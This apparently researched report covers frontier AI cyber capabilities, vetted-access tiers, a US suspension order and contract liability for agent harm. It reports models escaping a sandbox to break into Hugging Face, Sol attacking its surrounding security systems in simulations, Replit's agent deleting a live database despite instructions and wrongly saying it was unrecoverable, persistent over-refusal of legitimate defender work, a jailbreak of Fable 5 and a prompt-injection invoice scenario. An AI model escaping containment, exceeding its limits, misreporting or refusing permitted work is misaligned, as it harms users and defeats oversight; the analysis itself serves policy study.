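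In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) described similar work, in which OpenAI's models had generated patches for major browsers, the Linux kernel and the FreeBSD operating system. In August, OpenAI announced that its security model GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of V8's protective barriers. The model also found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's kernel that could let an attacker gain extra privileges. OpenAI was still working with others to disclose and repair those flaws.

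These totals come from companies that sell the models and may be generous about what counts as severe. The repaired flaws are better evidence because the software's maintainers had to accept that each one was real. For instance, anyone can look up Google's fix for V8 by its public identifier.

### OpenAI's two locks

OpenAI started by using identity checks to decide who could do higher-risk security work, through Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched alongside GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme.

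The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers on August 10. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the classifiers that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models OpenAI trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI tested how often each arrangement completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login system or combining several flaws into an attack.

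| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on this test, because OpenAI had also trained Sol to refuse such requests. OpenAI can turn off a classifier for one customer, but it had to make another model to remove the trained refusals. The 2% understates how useful Blue is, because the test didn't cover the tasks OpenAI intends it for, such as reviewing code and analysing malware.

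GPT-6 Astra needed tighter limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had given a model that rating. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks to strengthen safeguards.

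On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak. Paying ChatGPT users and API developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. By the end of the month, Amazon's customers could also use it, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

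The wider groups got less access than the first group. OpenAI initially limited advanced security work to a few "alpha testers", with Daybreak Blue to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI wouldn't name them. A wait of a few days gives defenders almost no time to fix anything, so public safety depended on the safeguards in the general version. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The classifiers provide further protection against requests that the model doesn't refuse.

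If Astra's monitoring for misaligned behaviour pauses a task, a person using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops.

Vetting can't stop an agent from attacking something its user never mentioned. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI later gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises in a simulation with similar opportunities to break in. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Daybreak Blue's customers use Sol with some of those safeguards removed. OpenAI advises them to run security work in isolated environments and to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions.

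### What an applicant has to prove

Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three tiers on October 6 and moved Glasswing's members to the highest one. The table combines Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with OpenAI's rules for Daybreak.

| Tier | What the company checks | What it unlocks | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Photo ID or business registration, the applicant's security work, log-in security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Paid personal plans, Team, Enterprise and API |
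| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Also the team's testing record, staff background checks and company-controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Enterprise and API, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Also an in-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Enterprise and API, up to 25 users |
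| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Identity, account security and legal declarations; individuals need hardware security keys | General models with fewer cyber safeguards | Approved workspaces and API projects |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | A separate approval for advanced work | Models trained for security research | Approved workspaces and API projects |

Access is much wider than in April, when Anthropic chose about 50 organisations. An independent researcher with a personal subscription can now apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. This check is much lighter, but it also unlocks less, since exploit development remains in a tier that individuals can't join.

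Most approvals cover only the applicant's own systems. Under Anthropic's programme, a security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. It can get this if its own staff run the model and deliver finished work, but Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI lets some large firms, including IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco, build its models into products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

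Instead of vetting each user, a developer can also offer a model only inside a finished product. In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run Claude Security, which scans enterprise customers' code. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when users have direct access and can steer the model towards harm. A company that can't get Mythos on the API can still get some of its benefits through the product.

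This is a sensible way to reduce misuse, but it won't prevent all of it, because a list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to an attacker even without working exploits. Anthropic intends the scans for code that customers own, so much of the protection depends on whether Anthropic can tell when someone has submitted another organisation's software.

### Defenders who were refused or left out

Axios reported in August that many defenders complained that models from several companies refused their legitimate work. On OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused more than four in ten advanced requests, even though its users had passed the company's checks. Security researchers had told OpenAI about these persistent refusals.

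Fable 5 also frustrated users outside the security profession. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different models, told Axios that the blocks were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that Fable 5.1 would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. Reductions that large suggest many of the original blocks had stopped harmless work.

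Other defenders had no access. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and companies would probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, so it reached at most roughly one in a thousand of those who would need the tools.

The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for rejection that have little to do with the applicant's intentions, so even an honest applicant can fail. One is the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over its access, which may depend on the country it works in. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For the Red Team tier, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers.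 These requirements are a reasonable way to screen out fake companies, but they favour established firms over new ones.

### The US government steps in

Three days after the June launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

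The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code.

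Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that such a narrow bypass didn't justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. The company supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The letter had given no details of the security concern.

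Anthropic had an interest in finding that the bypass was minor. But if its comparison is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers, who could have used other models. The bypass was an even weaker reason for applying the order to Mythos 5, because its users already had the cyber safeguards switched off and gained nothing new from a way round Fable's. Concern about foreign access to hacking skills would explain the order better, though the government didn't give that reason in the letter.

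On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing's other members, including those abroad.

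Anthropic also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The ratings would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. With such a scale, Anthropic and the government could have focused their disagreement in June on specific measures. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first measure, if Anthropic's tests were sound.

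OpenAI's next release was also affected. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a small group of partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview opened the next day to about 20 companies through the API and Codex. ChatGPT subscribers, who had often received OpenAI's agents first, had to wait.

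Accounts differ on how much control the government had. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was participating. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to the order Anthropic received. Yet in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making the process permanent because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. Anthropic's models were offline at the time, so OpenAI would have had good reason to agree to a request it disliked.

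### How long the limits last

A restriction can fail because someone gets past it or because the same capability becomes available elsewhere. According to news coverage in May, at least a few unauthorised parties had gained access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied this in its June 2 update on Glasswing, so it is safer to treat it as an unconfirmed press report.

Some leakage would be unsurprising. Suppose 200 organisations each give 25 people access, which is the current limit for the highest tier. That makes 5,000 people. If each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of losing control of their log-in, the chance of at least one loss in a year is

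1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

With a one in 1,000 chance, it rises above 99%. The figures are invented, and some log-ins are far better protected than others, but the example shows how a short list of organisations can still leave many ways in.

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded with stricter account security. Under Anthropic's current Defense Access rules, an API key must expire within seven days, and from December 15 members can't use long-lived keys at all. With an expiring key, the criminals who attacked the French retail chain would have lost access within one week instead of three, unless they could also steal the replacement key.

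Someone can copy a model without a stolen log-in by training another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. Collecting enough answers would be easy to notice if only 200 known organisations had access, but Fable 5's public release let a copier hide among ordinary customers. Anthropic worries that the resulting models could reach the public without adequate safeguards.

The fallback offers some protection against copying, because anyone collecting Fable 5's answers to security questions will mostly get answers from Opus 4.8. But if Mythos's hacking skills grew out of general coding ability, a model trained on Fable's ordinary programming answers might acquire some of those skills. Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect copying, whatever the subject, but they have to distinguish it from many programmers' legitimate requests.

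Rivals can also catch up on their own. On June 26, 80 days after the Mythos preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Sol needed about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI put safeguards on Sol, so criminals didn't immediately get the same tool.

An open-weight model would be more serious, since anyone who runs it can remove its safeguards. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reported at the start of July that a Chinese model had matched a top US model on key cybersecurity benchmarks. A benchmark result doesn't establish equal skill in real attacks, but it suggests that the lead is short. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December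 2026 and June 2027.

Anthropic's own cheaper models are catching up as well. On one of its cybersecurity tests, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Mythos 5.1 was about five weeks old when Anthropic offered Opus 5.5 to vetted defenders in October. Anthropic therefore can't limit access to this capability by restricting one model. It has to keep safeguards on each new model that reaches the same level and decide who can have them removed.

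### Is a few months' delay worth having?

The best argument for a delay is that its benefits can last after it ends. Once OpenBSD's maintainers have fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, attackers can't exploit that flaw against them, even with a rival model released six months later. The delay also gave Anthropic time to work on Fable's safeguards, and the company doubled the number of staff working on them in the last month before launch.

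Limiting access to a short list of organisations can also protect people outside them. Anthropic chose many suppliers whose software other organisations depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital may benefit from a repaired operating system without using Mythos. But it still has to install the update, and attackers can study a published patch to learn how to break into machines without it.

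The argument against restricting access is that it gives a private company power over who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that success in the security business used to depend largely on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, were among Glasswing's launch partners. A competitor without access had to use a weaker model.

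The companies making these choices also profit from them. Fortune reported that OpenAI considers defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue, and SiliconANGLE reported that the company offered Daybreak participants $1 billion in credits when it launched Astra. The credits could help hospitals and utilities that couldn't otherwise afford security work, but they could also make these organisations dependent on OpenAI's products. Outsiders can't easily tell how much commercial value affects which organisations OpenAI admits.

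Shevlane answered this objection in 2022 by saying that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. The events of June complicate that answer, because a defender abroad could meet all of Anthropic's requirements and still lose Mythos overnight if the US government ordered it. Government involvement reduced Anthropic's power, but mostly by adding a second gatekeeper that foreign defenders had no say over.

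On balance, the delay of Mythos Preview looks justified. Anthropic's partners were finding serious flaws very quickly, and the company had not finished the safeguards for a public version. The case for restricting a capability weakens once rivals offer something similar or repairs stall, so a company should have to keep justifying the restriction with evidence, including the number of flaws fixed. Anthropic now publishes its entry criteria, which makes favouritism easier to spot. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also reviews the new application, and it can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals from defenders whom the companies turn away.

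## Who is liable when an agent does harm?

Suppose a customer uses an agent to read their email and pay their bills. An attacker learns that a plumber recently did work for the customer, and emails an invoice in the plumber's name with the attacker's bank details. The attacker also hides text in the email stating that the customer has already approved the payment. The agent acts on the hidden text and transfers $4,800 to the attacker, and the customer still owes the plumber.

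The attacker is liable for the fraud, but the victim may never find out who it was. The loss could then fall on the person using the agent, the business that built it, the company that trained the model or a bank. Contracts settle much of this in advance, although some laws limit what they can do.

### What the contracts promise

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one contract for personal plans and a business contract that covers both the API and enterprise products. The table compares Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 edition of OpenAI's Services Agreement. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs if an outsider makes a claim against that side.

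| | Anthropic, personal | OpenAI, personal | Anthropic, business | OpenAI, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | None | None | Service will largely match its documentation |
| Liability cap | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments |
| Indemnity from the model company | None | None | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
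| Indemnity from the customer | Nearly any claim connected with their use | Only if the customer is a business or organisation | Claims about its inputs or policy violations | Claims about its applications, content or violations of the agreement |

A newer edition of OpenAI's business agreement took effect in January 2026. A machine-written summary from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, lists the same cap and intellectual property indemnity.

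The model companies' indemnities wouldn't help with the forged invoice. They cover, for example, a customer sued because the model's output resembles someone's copyrighted work, but not a customer whose agent pays the wrong person.

The caps on personal plans are also low. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude liability even for direct losses, so its subscriber might not get even that. OpenAI's consumer terms exclude only indirect losses, such as lost profits.

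Courts might not enforce all of these terms. Each contract limits liability only as far as the law allows. California law governs most of these contracts for American customers, and it doesn't let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or deliberate wrongdoing. OpenAI has separate consumer terms for Europe, where courts can strike out unfair terms.

Releasing an agent as a preview reduces the company's responsibility further. OpenAI's business agreement disclaims all liability for beta services, and its *Service terms* (2026) exclude them from the company's indemnities. A builder who adopts a new agent capability early, when its safeguards are least mature, may therefore also have the least contractual protection.

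### A homeowner with a personal plan

If the victim is a homeowner using a consumer app, the model company had the most control over what happened. It trained the model, designed how the product handles email and decided when the agent must ask before it pays. The homeowner could have compared the bank details with an earlier invoice, but only if the agent asked first and showed them.

The contracts still place responsibility on the user. Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for all "Actions", such as operating software on the user's behalf. OpenAI makes users of its agent features responsible for choosing suitable limits, for reviewing what the agent does and for "transactions made on your behalf". ConductAtlas dates OpenAI's agent clause to September 30, 2026.

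The homeowner could challenge Anthropic's clause because it defines Actions as things Anthropic's services do based on the user's inputs, and here the instruction came from an attacker. Anthropic could reply that the homeowner chose to connect the inbox, and that its terms disclaim losses arising from other people's content and services.

A court would probably examine the confirmation step. If the agent displayed an unfamiliar account number and the homeowner approved it, the company would have a good defence. Its defence would be much weaker if the agent paid without asking, or asked only whether to "pay the plumber". The court might also ask whether the company knew that such attacks worked. Prompt injection results that a company publishes are useful to customers, but customers' lawyers can also use them as evidence that the company knew about the risk.

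OpenAI tells users to report payment errors promptly to their bank or payment provider. In the United States, federal rules limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. But if a consumer gives someone the means to access their account, transfers that person makes generally count as authorised. The rules predate AI agents, and it isn't clear how they apply when a consumer gives that access to software and a criminal then tricks the software into making a transfer.

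### A property company with an enterprise plan

Now suppose a property company that manages 200 flats uses the agent. The company has more ways to prevent the loss, because its administrators can restrict the agent's tools and its finance department can require a matching purchase order. It also employs people who should know that criminals send fake invoices.

Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must evaluate whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". OpenAI's business agreement divides responsibility in much the same way.

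The liability cap may not matter here, because a $4,800 loss is well below the limit if the company spends $15,000 a year on the service. The company would have difficulty showing that the model company broke a promise, since Anthropic makes none about the quality of its service. An OpenAI customer has slightly stronger grounds for a claim. If OpenAI's documentation stated that the agent always asks before paying a new recipient, and it didn't ask, the customer could argue that the service failed to match its documentation. The two sides might still disagree about whether the stolen money was a direct or an indirect loss, and the agreement usually excludes indirect losses.

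A court or arbitrator would probably ask which controls were available and whether the company had turned them on. Large customers can negotiate their own contracts, so a bank may have better protection than the standard terms provide.

### Landlords using a builder's app

A builder might use the API to put the model in a bill-paying app for landlords. The builder decides whether the agent can pay a new account without approval, and whether text from an email can trigger a payment. The model company can make the model better at ignoring instructions planted in emails. The landlord sees only the app and may not know whose model it uses.

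A landlord who loses $4,800 would normally seek compensation from the agent's builder first, under the builder's terms. Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' terms, points out that a builder can accept duties to its customers that the model company doesn't accept. For example, the builder could promise to refund fraudulent payments, but it would have to pay for the refunds itself or buy insurance.

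If the same attack worked on 50 landlords, the losses would come to $240,000. If the builder had paid the model company $30,000 over the previous year, it could recover at most that amount from the company, and only if it proved a breach.

The builder's own liability may have no cap. Suppose the landlords also sue Anthropic. The builder's software sent the attacker's email to the API, so Anthropic could argue that the planted text was one of the builder's "Inputs". If that argument succeeded, the builder would have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages, unless an exception applied, such as Anthropic's own violation of the law. OpenAI's wording is broader, since customers cover claims related to their applications. Neither company's liability cap applies to indemnities. The model companies' own indemnities are therefore uncapped too, but they cover only intellectual property.

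The landlords' claim against the model company would be difficult anyway. They have no contract with it, so they aren't bound by its cap, but American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers when the only harm is financial. A court that did hear the case might ask whether the model company knew builders were using the model for payments, and what it had told them about prompt injection.

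Both contracts also make builders responsible for activity on their accounts, with no general exception for stolen API keys. Anthropic requires customers to report a compromised account promptly. A builder whose stolen key is used in a hacking campaign could therefore have to dispute the bill with the model company as well as deal with the break-in.

### When the usage policies require a human

Both companies require human review of some uses, however the customer accesses the model. In August 2025 Anthropic clarified that its extra requirements for high-risk uses applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, no longer has that limit. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses Claude to make certain recommendations about an individual, even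 if only the customer's own staff see the output.

The list includes recommendations about medical treatment, legal rights, investments, credit, insurance, housing and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it or delivers it as advice. The individual must also be told clearly that AI was involved. The review requirement has a few exceptions for decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim.

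Paying the plumber isn't on the list. Anthropic exempts business operations that don't involve advising or deciding about a specific individual, and it also exempts carrying out a decision that a person has already made. But if the property company used the same agent to rank rental applications or start an eviction, a qualified person would have to review its recommendations. The agent's access to a bank account allows the forged invoice to be paid, but it doesn't affect whether a use is on the list.

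OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) come closer to covering the payment. From November 20, 2026, they explicitly include transactions in a ban on automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The ban covers actions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests, in areas that include "financial activities and credit". A $4,800 payment from a homeowner's savings could fall under the ban, but a routine payment from a company's account is less likely to, because the ban concerns effects on a person.

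OpenAI doesn't give a dollar threshold, so builders have to decide what counts as high stakes. If a builder lets its agent pay large bills without review and OpenAI considers this a violation, the builder could lose access to the API and owe OpenAI an indemnity. Consumers face the same uncertainty because OpenAI lets its own agents make purchases and asks users for oversight "appropriate to the task".

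The homeowner or tenant usually can't enforce these policies. The model company enforces them, mainly by warning, restricting or suspending the customer.

### What courts have decided so far

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man booked flights after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted a page on the airline's website. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

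The decision came from a small claims tribunal, and other courts don't have to follow it. It also didn't consider whether a company that supplied the chatbot's technology should share the blame. Still, it would help the landlords, because it supports the principle that a business can't treat an automated system it puts in front of its customers as a separate party. The decision is less useful to the property company, which was using the agent itself and lost its own money.

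California has written a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the model company, the builder and the business using the agent.

However, AB 316 doesn't determine which of them should pay. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the loss, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was more at fault. In the landlords' case, the builder couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it could point to a landlord who had approved the payment. The model company could point to a builder that had never asked for approval.

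An agent can also harm the owner of a website it uses. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an agent that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same permissions as the user.

On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction ordering Perplexity to keep its agent out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Without settling the case, the judge found that Amazon would probably succeed in showing that Perplexity had the users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court temporarily suspended the order later that month.

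If the judge's reasoning survives, a homeowner's permission won't be enough to let an agent into a bank's website when the bank objects. Amazon sued the agent's supplier, not the shoppers, so a consumer release can expose the supplier to claims that its user terms don't control. With an API release, the builder would be the more obvious target.

Disputes between model companies and their customers may produce few public rulings, because OpenAI's consumer terms and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's business contracts send most disputes to private arbitration. OpenAI's consumers can opt out within 30 days or use a small claims court, which in California could hear a claim for $4,800. Anthropic's consumer terms send disputes to the ordinary courts in San Francisco.

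### How European law divides responsibility

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in the course of its work. Who has each role depends on whether the agent is released through an API, an enterprise product or a consumer app.

| | Provider of the model | Provider of the agent | Deployer |
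|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner's personal plan | Model company | Model company | None, because personal use is exempt |
| Property company's enterprise plan | Model company | Model company | Property company |
| Landlords' app on the API | Model company | Builder | Landlords who let property professionally |

Since August 2, 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had duties that include giving builders documentation about what their models can and can't do. The European Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later.

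The Act's heavier duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. Providers must manage the risks, test the system's accuracy and security, and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they agreed on a start date of August 2, 2028.

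Paying invoices isn't on the high-risk list either, so the delay makes little difference to the homeowner. The Act also relies on regulators and fines for enforcement. It doesn't give victims a general right to compensation, although a breach could support a claim under other laws.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to compensate people harmed by defective products. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence.

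Several of its rules would help the victim of a prompt injection attack. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, so a $100 cap wouldn't apply. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. If a builder's app is defective because of the model inside it, the victim may be able to claim from both the builder and the model company.

But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the homeowner couldn't use it to recover the $4,800. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, and only individuals can claim. If the hidden text had made the agent delete the homeowner's family photos, the homeowner might be able to claim the cost of restoring them. The property company couldn't claim even if the agent deleted all its tenancy records, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

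In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability, so liability for the forged invoice depends mostly on contracts and national law. Agents already on the market stay under the old rules rather than the new directive, although a substantial update may count as a new product.

### Does an API put responsibility in the right place?

Supporters of an API release can argue that it gives responsibility to the people best placed to control how the agent is used, though critics can object that these people can't inspect the model. An accident at Replit, which makes tools for building software, supports the first argument.

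In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent, which ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Lemkin had told the agent not to make any more changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It also incorrectly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and didn't blame the model's supplier. Replit offered Lemkin a refund and began automatically separating test databases from live ones. The model had issued a destructive command, but Replit had built the product that let it reach live data, and could fix that without changing the model or waiting for Anthropic. Masad's apology was a business decision, not a legal finding, so another builder might respond differently, especially if the data could not be recovered.

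A traditional test of negligence helps compare the precautions that builders and model companies could take. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American judge suggested that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.

Suppose the bill-paying app has 10,000 users, and each year one in 1,000 pays a forged invoice for $4,800. The expected loss is

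10,000 × 0.001 × $4,800 = $48,000 a year.

If checking new bank details with the user stops 90% of these payments, it saves $43,200 a year. A builder that could add this check for $10,000 a year would be careless to leave it out.

Suppose 100 similar builders use the same model, and the model company could halve the success rate of these attacks by spending $1 million a year on training. If none of the builders checks bank details, the training saves $2.4 million a year and is worth the cost. If they all do, only $480,000 in annual losses remains, and the training saves $240,000, which is less than it costs. For this kind of harm, the builders' check is the better investment, and it makes sense to hold builders responsible for the harm.

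These numbers are invented, and they depend on the builder having an easy and reliable check. Payments are easy to check because a program can compare account numbers. It is much harder to check whether an agent has left a crucial warning out of a summary or revealed a trade secret in an email. A builder may have no good way to prevent those errors except to choose a better model, which requires knowing how the available models behave.

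*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the most recent edition, suggests that this information is often missing. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents they surveyed, and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. Nearly all the agents relied on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so a weakness in one model could affect many products.

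A large builder may get more information privately, and any builder can run its own attacks against the model. But builders can't inspect the model's training, and a small one can't match Anthropic's and OpenAI's pre-release testing. An evaluation of the model company's own agent may not help much, because the builder uses different instructions and tools.

The two arguments therefore apply to different failures. It is fair to hold the builder responsible when its agent can empty a bank account without approval, and the model company when its model resists planted instructions much less often than its documentation suggests. The standard contracts don't make this distinction consistently. OpenAI promises that its service will match its documentation, which could support a claim against it for the second failure. Anthropic makes no such promise, and both companies cap what a builder could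 recover. A model company could accept more responsibility without insuring every payment. For example, it could publish attack success rates for a standard API setup and agree to a higher liability cap if the model performs substantially worse than those rates.
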